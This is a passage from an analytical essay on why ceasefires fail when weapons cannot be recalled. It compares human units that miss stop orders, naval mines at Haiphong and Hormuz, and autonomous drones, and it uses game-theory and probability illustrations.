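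Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the crisis at the State Department, later wrote that one of the teams blew up a Cuban factory on 8 November. If so, the attack came nine days after the halt, while the two governments were still negotiating over Soviet bombers in Cuba. Khrushchev could have taken it as proof that Kennedy's promise not to invade was worthless. But neither side raised the explosion in the talks, and it seems to have changed nothing. A sabotage team in hostile territory resembles a weapon that has lost its communications link. It carries out a plan that its government approved under different circumstances, and every radio message it sends could give it away.

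The political scientist Scott Sagan describes a different failure in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane on a routine air-sampling flight near the North Pole got lost and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. Kennedy reportedly said, "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word", but nobody had ordered the flight cancelled, because the leaders managing the crisis had not thought about it.

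Moscow had also sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. They could receive orders only when they came near the surface, where American ships and aircraft were searching for them. Washington told Moscow that American ships would drop small explosive charges as a signal to surface, but the Soviet captains later said they never received this message. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped such charges around the submarine B-59.

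Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, gave the best-known account of what happened next, published by the National Security Archive with other Soviet recollections. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had been unable to reach Moscow. He wondered aloud whether war had already started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him, and B-59 surfaced instead. Other veterans have disputed parts of this story, but in every version, men without orders had to work out from noises and explosions whether they were at war. The commander of U-2326 had done the same in 1945 and had slowly moved towards the right conclusion. If Orlov is right, Savitsky came close to wrongly deciding that war had begun, which could have been disastrous.

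### Iran, April 2026

Iran had warned that word of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units. Hegseth said that Iran would be wise to find a carrier pigeon for its troops in remote places. TWZ traces the units' decentralised command to lessons from Iran's twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025.

The ceasefire announcement came late on 7 April in Washington, which was early morning on 8 April in the Gulf. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's account, Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates warned of incoming Iranian missiles shortly after the announcement, and the firing then paused. An oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island later came under attack, at about 10 am according to NPR's *A fragile U.S.-Iran ceasefire shows cracks as attacks continue across the region* (2026). A short time later the Emirates' air defences were firing at a missile barrage and Kuwait faced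 a wave of drones. Kuwait counted 28 that day and reported severe damage to three power and desalination plants. At about 1 pm a strike hit a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main pipeline to the Red Sea.

As the previous section argued, late orders explain the first missiles better than the attacks that followed the pause. A drone flying at 180 km per hour covers the 250 km from the Iranian coast to Kuwait in less than an hour and a half, so the drones that reached Kuwait during the morning were not already in the air when the ceasefire was announced. Crews launched them hours later, either because they had still not heard about the ceasefire or because they had decided to attack.

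Iran said that it was retaliating for the refinery attack, which happened at 10 am in Iran, or 9:30 am in Kuwait. But one count of the drones over Kuwait starts at 8 am Kuwaiti time. Any drone that crossed into Kuwait in the 90 minutes before the attack cannot have been a response to it. The reports do not give a time for each drone, so the number that crossed before the attack cannot be determined from them.

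A local commander who received the order on time and meant to obey it could still have fired again, because the order was conditional. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran's forces would cease their operations "if attacks against Iran are halted". The country's Supreme National Security Council said its hands were "on the trigger" and promised to answer the slightest mistake with full force. A commander who then heard that a refinery was burning could have believed that he was allowed to fire. Israel's military denied attacking the refinery, but he would have had no way to check.

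Iranian-backed militias in Iraq also kept up drone attacks near Baghdad's airport that Wednesday. They have their own leaders, and it is unclear whether anyone in Tehran had ordered them to stop.

The ceasefire survived the day, and the two governments later extended it, but doubt about whether the order had arrived still deterred shipping. Only three ships passed through the Strait of Hormuz on 8 April, compared with 120 to 150 on a normal day before the war. Erik Broekhuizen, a shipbroker, told NPR that shipowners did not know whether all the regional commanders had "gotten the memo" to stop attacking vessels. Iran had also reportedly closed the strait again in protest at Israeli strikes on Lebanon, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in traffic came from doubt about the order.

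### How machines would differ

A person who misses a stop order can still learn from other sources that the fighting has ended. The commander of U-2326 learned this from a foreign news broadcast, and Warrington from the enemy. A machine that accepts only coded orders from its own side would not have responded to either message.

People can also act on news they only half believe. U-2326's commander trusted the Norwegian station enough to let a convoy go, but not enough to surrender. Horowitz and Scharre think this freedom helps control escalation. Commanders cannot foresee every situation their forces will meet, so sending autonomous systems into a crisis ties leaders to actions they chose beforehand. Programmers could tell a weapon to hold fire when the evidence is unclear, but they would have to decide in advance what counts as unclear.

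The four cases suggest that human judgement is less reliable than this argument implies. Warrington fired before he checked. U-2326's commander was still chasing a tanker after five days of radio silence. Some German captains heard the order and carried on, and some Iranian units may have done so too. A working machine stops when it receives a valid stop order, because it has no ambition or desire for revenge that could lead it to disobey.

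Which kind of force stops more reliably therefore depends on how many units the order reaches. Let r be the share that receives it, d the share of human receivers who disobey, and h the share of human non-receivers who hold fire anyway. Assume that every machine that receives the order stops, and that no other machine does. Then the share still attacking is:

**People: r × d + (1 − r) × (1 − h)**

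**Machines: 1 − r**

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the people who receive the order disobey it (d) and 30% of those who miss it hold fire (h). If the order reaches half of a force of 1,000 units (r = 50%), 375 human units keep attacking, compared with 500 machines. If it reaches 90%, the figures are 115 and 100. The two are equal when r = h ÷ (h + d), which is about 86% here. Autonomous weapons are most useful where communications are poor, and r is likely to be low there.

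Human units also differ from one another. Dönitz's order went out to 45 submarines in the Atlantic whose captains had different radios, temperaments and ideas of duty, and most of the captains who missed it sank nothing in the days that followed. If 45 uncrewed vehicles with the same software miss a stop order, they will all apply the same rule to any target they meet, and if that rule is to attack, there will be no captains aboard who might decide to hold fire.

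## Mines, which cannot be told to stop

A naval mine can attack long after the people who laid it have gone home. It explodes when a ship sets off its trigger, and most mines have no communications link through which anyone could cancel the attack. *Mine warfare and mind games* (Finley, Toropin and McHugh, 2026) quotes Scott Savitz, a mine-warfare researcher at the American think tank RAND, who says that some areas mined in the two world wars are still uncleared because the work takes so much time and money. Governments have therefore often had to make peace while mines they could not recall were still active.

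### How far the parallel goes

The simplest naval mines explode on contact. Influence mines use sensors instead, and Axios' *How Iran mining the Strait of Hormuz could threaten the world* (2026) describes some that listen for the characteristics of particular vessels. Others react to the change in water pressure as a ship passes. Designers can add a delay before the mine becomes active, a counter that lets the first few ships pass unharmed, and a timer that eventually switches the mine off or blows it up. People choose these settings before they lay the mine, and the settings still apply if the war ends, as they do for an autonomous weapon that has lost its communications link.

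A few mines have a link to an operator. In the Second World War, coastal defenders ran cables from the shore to some harbour mines so that an operator could turn them off for friendly ships. Other mines resemble more complex autonomous weapons. CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. When its sensors detected a submarine, it released the torpedo, which homed in on the target.

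Most mines stay where someone put them, and this is their biggest difference from a drone. The navy that laid them can mark them on a chart, warn ships away and hand over the chart when the war ends. A submarine drone that travels at three knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 16,000 square nautical miles a day after its last contact, which is too large an area to mark usefully on a chart. Ships also have to come to a mine, so shipowners can avoid it by keeping their vessels in port or using another route, but a weapon that searches for targets may find a ship that has stayed well away from the fighting.

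Mines also select targets in a much simpler way. An influence mine compares a few measurements with its settings, while a more advanced weapon might compare camera images with stored ones and pass over several ships before attacking one. The advanced weapon's behaviour is harder to predict, but it might also avoid some mistakes. For example, a mine that reacts to engine noise may not distinguish a troop carrier from a ferry of the same size.

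Mines outlast the mobile weapons described earlier, so comparing the two probably overstates how long an autonomous weapon would remain dangerous. The comparison also understates how hard the weapon would be to avoid.

### Haiphong, 1972–1973

On 9 May 1972, aircraft from the American carrier Coral Sea dropped 36 mines into the approaches to Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. President Nixon announced the mining on television as it happened and said that foreign ships already in North Vietnamese ports would have "three daylight periods to leave in safety". Timers kept the mines inactive until 11 May. Some ships left before then, but 27 stayed in Haiphong for the rest of the year rather than cross the minefield.

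The delay before the mines became active let Nixon close the port without firing on a Soviet or Chinese ship. If he had blockaded it with warships, an American captain might have had to decide whether to sink a Soviet freighter that refused to turn back, whereas the mines left each freighter's captain to decide whether to take the risk. Nixon still went to Moscow for a summit two weeks later. The Soviet leaders had their own reasons for not cancelling it, including an arms control treaty that was almost ready to sign, so the timers were only part of the reason it went ahead. They helped because the mines became active when Nixon had said they would. If one had become active a day early and sunk a Soviet ship on its way out, his announcement would have looked like a trap.

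A timer controls when a mine can attack but not what sets it off. On 4 August 1972, American aircrews saw about two dozen mines explode off the North Vietnamese coast within 30 seconds. The US Navy concluded that a solar storm had disturbed the Earth's magnetic field enough to trigger the mines' magnetic sensors. The explosions mattered little in the middle of a war, but during a ceasefire the Navy would have had to explain them quickly to a suspicious enemy.

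The mines also had timers that made them inert or destroyed them after a set period, so the Americans had to keep laying new ones to keep the ports closed. Over eight months they dropped more than 11,000, most of them ordinary bombs fitted with mine sensors, and many of these fell in rivers and canals. The timers made the campaign more expensive, but they also meant that Washington could end it by no longer sending aircraft and letting the minefields gradually expire.

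Article 2 of the Paris peace agreement of 27 January 1973 required the United States to "remove, permanently deactivate or destroy all the mines" in North Vietnam's waters. The US Navy did the work between February and July in Operation End Sweep, using ten ocean minesweepers and about 45 helicopters, many of which towed equipment that imitated a ship's magnetic field. The sweepers set off only one mine, on 9 March, because most of the others had already expired.

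The Navy could have waited for the remaining mines' timers to run out, but shipowners could not tell a dead mine on the seabed from a live one. To show that the main channel was safe, the Navy packed an old landing ship with foam to keep it afloat and had a small volunteer crew sail it repeatedly over the minefield. A government with silent submarine drones at sea after a ceasefire would face a similar problem. It might know that the drones' batteries had run out, but its former enemy would have to take its word for it.

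The United States suspended the clearance twice, briefly at the end of February during a dispute over the release of American prisoners, and again from mid-April to mid-June, when it accused North Vietnam of breaking the agreement. These pauses were fairly safe because timers had already disabled most of the mines. Otherwise, each week of delay would have put ships at risk, and a sinking could have endangered the agreement that Washington was trying to enforce. The timers let Washington use the mines as a signal it could control. It could announce when the danger would start, let it expire, and then bargain over the clearance with little risk of an accidental attack.

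### Thailand and Cambodia, 2025

Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 over disputed parts of their border. On 26 October their prime ministers signed a joint declaration in Kuala Lumpur, with President Trump as a witness. Both sides agreed to withdraw heavy weapons from the border, accept observers from other Southeast Asian countries and clear mines. Thailand also agreed to release 18 captured Cambodian soldiers.

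On 10 November a landmine exploded under a Thai patrol in Sisaket province, injuring four soldiers, one of whom lost a foot. Thailand said Cambodian troops had laid the mine recently. Cambodia denied laying any new mines and said this one was left over from earlier wars. Thailand suspended the declaration the same day and did not release the prisoners.

Either account could have been true. Decades of war left millions of mines in Cambodia, many of them near this border. Thailand argued that the mine was a PMN-2, a Soviet-designed type its own army did not use, and that its soldiers had found mines nearby in good condition. Several other Thai soldiers had lost feet or legs to mines since July. But fighters in Cambodia were already using the PMN-2 in the 1980s, and its plastic case ages slowly, so the model, though it may help to identify who laid a mine, is weak evidence of when it was laid.

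The dispute depended on when the mine was laid. If someone had laid it in 1985, the explosion was an accident that joint clearance might have prevented. If Cambodian soldiers had laid it that autumn, they had broken both the declaration and the Ottawa Convention, an anti-personnel mine ban that both countries had joined. Thailand decided within hours, before outside observers could have investigated thoroughly.

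Two days after the explosion, gunfire at a border village killed a Cambodian civilian. On 8 December, after another clash that each government blamed on the other, Thailand began air strikes. About a hundred people died and more than half a million left their homes before a new ceasefire on 27 December. The explosion had led Thailand to suspend the arrangements that might have kept these later clashes small, but it was only one cause of the fighting. Four weeks passed between the explosion and the air strikes, and the two governments were also arguing about territory, prisoners and troop positions.

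Many autonomous weapons would be easier to date than a mine, because they can operate for only a limited time after launch. If a Harpy, which can fly for nine hours at most, attacks a radar four days into a ceasefire, somebody must have launched it after the ceasefire began. A submarine drone with a month of battery is more like the mine in Sisaket, because for the first month of a ceasefire its owner could claim, truthfully or not, that it left port before the ceasefire began. A launch record could show when it left, but the other side would have little reason to trust a record held by the owner.

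### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 2 March an official of Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the strait closed, according to Chihi's *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* The minelaying that followed fits a plan described in a declassified CIA report from 2009. The report, cited in the Stimson Center's *Five Things to Know About Iranian Minelaying*, said that Iran would use "a few mines or the threat of mining" to deter shipping.

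Nobody outside Iran knows how many mines it laid. Axios gave an estimate of ten in mid-March, and Gulf News' *Iran's Hormuz trap* (2026) reported at least a dozen by 23 March, including a moored type with magnetic and acoustic sensors. On 21 April a senior Pentagon official told members of Congress that there might be 20 or more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Clearing Strait of Hormuz of mines could take 6 months* (2026). Iran had floated some of them into place using GPS. On 23 April, two weeks into that month's ceasefire, Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) reported a second round of minelaying. In June a trade body for tanker owners put the number in the centre of the strait at about 80, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *80 Mines Are Blocking Normal Navigation in Hormuz Strait* (2026).

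Iran's deputy foreign minister, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, denied that his country was laying mines. As late as 25 April, Finley and colleagues thought it unclear whether Iran had deployed any, because the government had spoken only of the "likelihood" of mines on the usual routes. The later American clearance operation makes it very likely that some mines existed, but the number remains uncertain.

#### The missing records

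In April, US officials told the New York Times that Iran could not find all of its mines. According to Chihi's summary, Iranian forces had laid them haphazardly, might not have recorded every position, and might have lost some to currents. President Trump had tied the ceasefire to the "full, immediate and safe" reopening of the strait. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the reopening would have to allow for "technical constraints". If the US officials were right, Iran's leaders could not have kept a promise to reopen the strait quickly even if they had wanted to.

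Statements by Iranian officials, however, imply that Iran had usable records of the mines' locations. In the first days of the ceasefire, another deputy foreign minister, Saeed Khatibzadeh, said that the strait was open to any ship that coordinated with Iran to avoid the mines (Council on Foreign Relations, *Confusion Mounts Over Iran War Ceasefire*, 2026). In August his colleague Kazem Gharibabadi said that only Iran knew where the mines were (Kazianis, *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, 2026).

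Each government had a reason to prefer its own version. The American account made Iran look incompetent. Iran wanted ships to ask its permission and use its route, in some cases for a fee, and shipowners would not pay to use the route if Iran did not know where the mines were. When Araghchi cited "technical constraints", Iran might have lost track of its mines, or it might have wanted an excuse to keep the strait closed. A negotiator on the other side would find it very hard to tell which.

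Missing records also make clearance slower. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 mines lie in a channel and that each search independently has a 95% chance of finding any given mine. After one search, about four mines remain on average, and the chance that none remain is less than 2%. The chance that the channel is clear rises to about 82% after two searches and about 99% after three. With a complete record, searchers can look for the missing mines where Iran laid them and stop once they have accounted for all 80. Without one, they have to search the whole channel repeatedly and still cannot be certain that it is clear. Real searches may not be independent, because a mine buried in mud may escape every one.

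#### Six months and thirty days

At the briefing on 21 April, the Pentagon official estimated that fully clearing the strait could take six months and said the work was unlikely to start before the war ended. A Pentagon spokesman called the reported information inaccurate. When reporters asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the estimate three days later, he did not deny it but would not give a timeline.

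The memorandum that the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June set a deadline about a sixth as long as the Pentagon's estimate. Its fifth paragraph, as published in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), provided for shipping to resume immediately and for traffic to be restored within 30 days, taking into account "de-mining by the Islamic Republic of Iran". Iran promised only its "best efforts" to arrange safe passage.

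Other parts of the deal depended on this one. Under the fourth paragraph, the United States would lift its naval blockade over the same 30 days, letting ships through in proportion to the traffic that Iran restored. Talks on a final agreement were to begin only once both sides had started to carry out several paragraphs, including the fifth. Slow mine clearance could therefore delay the lifting of the blockade, which could give Iran a reason to delay something else.

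In late June, about 25 ships a day passed through the strait, down from about 125 before the war. Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) argued that traffic could not recover unless the central channel reopened. Many captains had turned off their location signals to avoid Iranian forces, which made it harder to clear mines safely around them.

The two sides also disagreed about who should do the work. France offered to help clear the strait with its allies, but Gharibabadi said only Iran would do it, according to *Only Iran can demine Hormuz Strait under MoU with US* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. An Iranian force with poor records might have needed the help most, but foreign minehunters would also have learned how many mines there were, and Iran would have lost some of its control over the strait. In Doha on 30 June and 1 July, negotiators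 returned to issues they had supposedly settled two weeks earlier, mainly shipping in the strait, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

Davenport (2026) writes in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the ceasefire broke down after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated, so mines did not end it. By the time the 30 days ran out on 17 July, the two countries were fighting again. Nobody can know whether Iran would have met the deadline in peacetime. The best available comparison is the American operation, which took four and a half months to clear two shipping lanes.

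#### Clear lanes and disputed explosions

Admiral Brad Cooper, commander of US forces in the Middle East, announced on 27 August that those lanes were free of mines. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) describes a video in which he said divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft had done the work. Cooper did not say how many mines they had found. Trump had gone further two days earlier, saying all mines were gone from the strait's international waters. On the day of Cooper's announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes.

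Iran had by then proposed a different solution. *Iran and Oman Unveil Framework for Future Management of Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) describes a plan for a temporary shipping corridor and joint mine clearance by the two countries.

On 30 August American forces struck two rocket launchers on Larak Island that they said were about to fire new mines into the strait. Iran responded with missiles and drones aimed at two air bases in Jordan. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update August 31 2026* (2026) notes that the American strikes were the first on Iran in a month. It also says Iran wanted ships to keep worrying about mines in the international lanes because the fear pushed them into Iranian waters, where Iran could impose its rules and charge fees.

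In March, Iran had denied American accusations that it was laying mines. But from 31 August, Iran repeatedly announced that ships had hit mines, while American commanders said that none had. In September, both governments agreed that a Panama-flagged tanker had been damaged. Iran blamed a mine, but US Central Command said that an Iranian missile had hit the ship in August and a drone had hit it again that weekend, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Denies Iran’s Claim that Oil Tanker Hit Mine in Hormuz* (2026). American forces rejected more such claims in late October, according to Hilotin's *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'* (2026).

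A mine is a convenient explanation for an attack. Somebody has to order a drone strike on a tanker, and the victim's allies may retaliate, but Iran can blame the captain if the tanker hits a mine on a route it had told ships not to use. Stickings and Watkins (2026) report in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* that by November Iran was claiming mine strikes almost daily, and that naval experts doubted the claims. On 25 November the Revolutionary Guards' navy said that two oil tankers had hit mines and caught fire on an unauthorised route. On 1 December EconoTimes' *Mine-Strike Reports Deepen Strait of Hormuz Shipping Fears* (2026) relayed a claim about another vessel near Ghanam Island, but described the reports as unverified.

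The shipping advisory of 12 November, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026), supports the doubters. It lists four new attacks on tankers. Unknown projectiles hit three of them, and the entry for the fourth does not name a weapon. But the centre had not dismissed the danger of mines, because it also told crews to watch for attempts to lay them in and around the lanes. About 34 ships a day were passing with American help, and other trackers counted at most a dozen or so more. In 2025, 138 ships had passed each day. Missiles, drones and the American blockade also kept ships away, so these figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to mines.

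A government does not need to lay many mines to benefit from them. Emma Salisbury of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told Finley and colleagues that "you just have to make people believe that you've laid mines". She said that even after a thorough clearance, Iran could announce that the Americans had missed some. After a ceasefire, a government with submarine drones could similarly claim that several were still at sea and out of contact, and that only ships on its approved route were safe. Its rivals would find this difficult to disprove until the drones' longest possible battery life had passed, and a claim about mines without timers has no such time limit.

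Iran's latest offer suggests that lost mines were not the main obstacle to reopening the strait by the end of 2026. Through Qatari mediators, Iran proposed reopening it within 48 hours if Washington met conditions that included ending the blockade and the war on all fronts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines*. Nobody can clear an unknown number of mines from a busy strait in two days. Iran may have meant only that it would stop attacking ships, or it may have known that few mines remained on the routes it planned to open.

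## How a late attack can end a ceasefire

Whether an attack after the deadline ends a ceasefire depends on how both sides respond. The government under attack has to guess whether anyone intended it, then decide whether to retaliate. If the other side does not know that one of its own weapons struck first, any retaliation will look like an unprovoked attack.

### The retaliation chain

Israel and Iran went through most of these steps on the morning of 24 June 2025, after the second of the two late Iranian attacks mentioned earlier. The attack came three and a half hours after their ceasefire began, according to Ynetnews' *Trump rebukes Israel for 'unloading' over Iran after ceasefire agreed*. *Israel-Iran ceasefire is in effect, Trump says* (Mednick, Gambrell and Lidman, 2025) cites an Israeli official who said that Israel intercepted both missiles. Iran's military denied firing them. It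 also said that Israel had continued its own strikes for 90 minutes after the deadline, Al-Monitor (2025) reported. Israel's finance minister vowed that "Tehran will tremble", and Israeli aircraft struck a radar site north of the city.

President Trump told reporters that Iran may have fired by mistake. He offered no public evidence, and Iran said it had fired nothing, but his guess gave Israel a reason to limit its attack to one radar site. Israel called off a larger attack after Trump spoke to its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Without that call, Israel would probably have bombed Tehran again, and Iran would have had to decide whether to retaliate.

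A missile crew that fires after a ceasefire begins may have been ordered to fire, or may have disobeyed a stop order or never heard it. With an autonomous weapon, it is also possible that nobody intended that particular attack. In a CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that an opponent may be unable to tell whether such an attack is a signal from political leaders or an accident, even when the weapon has worked as designed.

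The victim also has to guess quickly why it was attacked. Thailand suspended its agreement with Cambodia within hours of the mine explosion in Sisaket, but working out from wreckage how a drone chose its target can take weeks.

### Proving that a weapon was out of contact

A government may say that it launched the weapon before the ceasefire and could not contact it afterwards, but its own launch record will not persuade the victim. A wreck without an antenna proves that the weapon could not have received an order, but it does not show when the weapon was launched, and a government that planned to cheat would choose exactly that kind of weapon. An honest government may withhold better evidence that would clear it, such as recall codes or patrol routes, because that evidence would help the enemy if the war resumed.

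It is easy to say that a weapon was out of contact, so governments that attacked on purpose will say it too. The explanation is persuasive only to the extent that those governments would find it hard to give. As an invented example, suppose the victim thinks at first that there is a 60% chance the attack was an accident. If honest and dishonest governments would all give the explanation, hearing it leaves the chance at 60%. If all honest governments but only half of the dishonest ones would give it, the chance rises to 75%.

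A government could exploit this doubt by launching weapons without communication links just before a ceasefire and disowning whatever they hit. A victim that already wants to go back to war can also exploit it by calling a real accident deliberate, and the other side will struggle to prove otherwise.

### Ceasefires that survived attacks

Governments that want a ceasefire often tolerate attacks they know are deliberate. On 7 June 2026 Israel bombed the southern suburbs of Beirut, and Iran responded by firing missiles at Israel. Israel then struck central and western Iran, including a petrochemical factory, and Iran fired again. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel and Iran appear to pause strikes after trading fire* describes this as their first exchange of fire since the April ceasefire. Trump called for an immediate stop, and five governments in the region pressed for one. Within hours Iran's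 military command announced that it was halting offensive strikes, and Netanyahu implied that the round was over. Nine days later the American and Iranian presidents signed their memorandum.

One stray drone could end a ceasefire that has survived several waves of acknowledged missile attacks. Iran was able to end the June exchange by promising to stop because its commanders controlled the missiles, but a government that cannot contact its weapons cannot promise that the next one will not strike. The amount of violence was also a poor guide to whether the ceasefire would last, since the drone attacks on two ships that led to its collapse in July were much smaller than the June exchange.

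A few Ukrainian drones hit or crashed on Russian territory early on 9 May 2026, after the Russia–Ukraine ceasefire of 9 to 11 May had begun. These were probably late attacks. *A mutual ceasefire on Victory Day. Day 1539 of the war* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, attributes them to attacks launched the day before. Nobody has shown that these drones chose their own targets, or that Kyiv tried to recall them and failed.

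Russia did not respond with long-range strikes. The Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a group of investigators who follow the war, found that such strikes stopped completely while the ceasefire lasted, although drones kept flying near the front. Ground fighting also continued. Russia's defence ministry counted 23,802 Ukrainian violations by 11 May, and Ukraine counted 180 clashes in a single day, according to Pruchnicka and Papachristou (2026), in *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire*. Each side said its troops were responding to the other's attacks, but Russia did not end the ceasefire early over the violations it alleged.

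Russia may have held back because the pause was useful to it. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow’s Victory Day ceasefire reduced combat but became Russia’s stockpile window* (2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War's assessment that Russia used the pause to bring up reserves, and OSW says that both armies rotated and reinforced their troops. Ukraine proposed an extension, but Russia refused and attacked with 216 drones on the night of 12 May. The ceasefire was also a mild test because it lasted only three days.

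The Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 were meant to end the earlier phase of the war in Ukraine. International monitors recorded more than 1.5 million violations between 2016 and 2021, according to the Berlin think tank GPPi (2025). The agreements formally remained in place throughout that period, but Russia still invaded in February 2022. A government can therefore tolerate violations for years without making peace.

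### Experiments with mistakes

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study the choice between absorbing an attack and retaliating. In each round, two players each decide whether to give up something small to give the other a larger benefit. Both do well if both keep giving, but in any single round each gains by refusing, which is called defecting.

Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. If both sides use it and A strikes by accident, B strikes back in the next round, A retaliates in the round after that, and the two keep taking turns until another accident interrupts them. If each side instead answers only two strikes out of three, one accident leads to an average of two further strikes before the retaliation stops.

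In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 384 people played the game for money. In most versions, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner's defection was accidental or intended. After each round, the game had a seven-in-eight chance of continuing.

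In games with mistakes where cooperation could benefit players, they kept cooperating in 63 to 77% of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection. In comparable games without mistakes, the figure was 13 to 42%. The successful strategies did not punish the first defection, and many also returned to cooperating after a punishment.

The frequency of mistakes also affected cooperation. In the version with the largest reward for cooperating, players cooperated 78% of the time without mistakes and 82% when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen, but only 59% when it reversed one in eight. When the benefit of cooperating was only one and a half times its cost, defecting every time was the most common strategy and earned the most. Patience earned players more only when both had enough to gain from continuing, which fits the ceasefires of May and June 2026.

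The experiment differs from a ceasefire in that the players knew the error rate and could not change it. A government can raise its own error rate by sending out more weapons it cannot recall, and its opponent may not know how many there are.

Wu and Axelrod's *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares two ways of changing tit-for-tat to help it recover from mistakes. A generous player leaves some defections unpunished, while a contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. Generosity works well against players who have not adapted to mistakes. Contrition restores cooperation even faster when the players have adapted to them.

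A government can show contrition only for a mistake it knows about. If it has lost contact with its weapons, it may not know that one of them has struck. It will then deny the attack in good faith and see the retaliation as the first violation of the ceasefire. Keeping track of which weapons are still out therefore helps even when nobody can recall them, because the government can then recognise its own accident and hold its fire.

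### How many attacks to tolerate

Timmermans (2021) found in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* that the most forgiving strategies generally cope best with mistakes but are also easier to exploit.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that the number of stray attacks in the first month of a ceasefire follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two. This distribution describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate, and the chance of exactly k attacks is e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!. Suppose also that the victim tolerates a set number of attacks and ends the ceasefire at the next one.

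| Attacks tolerated | Chance that the ceasefire survives the month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 3 | 85.7% |
| 4 | 94.7% |

A limit of three also allows a cheat three unpunished attacks, but any accidental attacks by its own weapons count toward the same limit. If it made three deliberate attacks on the first day, any later accident would end the ceasefire, and the ceasefire's chance of survival would fall back to 13.5%. A more patient cheat could wait until the last day and use whatever remained of the limit, about 1.2 attacks on average.

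Stray attacks may also come in clusters. Suppose the recall works half the time, leaving no stray attacks, and fails half the time, leaving an average of four. The overall mean is still two. A ceasefire that cannot tolerate any stray attacks now has a 50.9% chance of surviving, because half the time there are none. But one that can tolerate three has only a 71.7% chance.

Tolerating some attacks helps less when many weapons are deployed. With the twenty undersea vehicles from the earlier model, each with 30 days of battery and no contact, a ceasefire that can survive three attacks has about a 20% chance of lasting until the batteries run out. Having the vehicles check for orders once a day would protect the ceasefire far better.

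### Agreements that manage accidents

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna argues that a ceasefire agreement can help peace last by changing the parties' incentives, making their intentions clearer, and managing accidents. Accidents matter in her argument because two governments that both want peace can still go back to war over an incident that neither intended. An agreement can make such incidents rarer, for example by moving the armies apart, and can provide a way to settle them before either side retaliates.

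In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, particularly those with demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers or joint commissions to resolve disputes. This might be because enemies who are ready to stop fighting find it easier to agree on detailed terms. Fortna tested this with hazard analysis, a statistical method that estimates the risk of war resuming at each point after it stops. The link remained after accounting for how decisive the victory was, how much the war had cost and how strong each side was. No such analysis can fully measure how much leaders privately want peace, so that desire may still explain part of the link.

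Some of these measures suit autonomous weapons better than others. A demilitarised zone keeps nervous soldiers apart, but a long-range drone can fly across it. In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, a study by the think tank RAND, Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) say that a zone in Ukraine might have to be much wider than past ones because weapons have improved. They consider joint commissions the most useful way to resolve disputes. Officers from both sides could use such a commission to examine the wreckage of a stray weapon together before their governments reacted.

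The Minsk monitors had no mandate to say who was responsible for a violation, and Charap and colleagues list the lack of accountability among the reasons the agreements failed. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* argues that uncertainty about who broke the ceasefire encourages both sides to cheat, and that new monitors should be able to name the violator publicly.

Monitors would also need to establish when a stray weapon was launched. Charap and colleagues recommend radars on tethered balloons that can trace fire back to its source. A neutral radar log showing that a drone took off before the deadline would be much better evidence than its owner's word. Radar would not help with a submarine drone that left port unseen a month earlier. The parties would also have to agree to the monitoring, and *Enabling Peace*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), warns that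 they may attack the equipment.

### The armistice rules of 1907

An armistice is a formal agreement between warring parties to suspend military operations. The Regulations attached to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 have six articles on armistices.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 36 | An armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If it has no fixed length, either side may resume fighting at any time after giving the agreed warning. |
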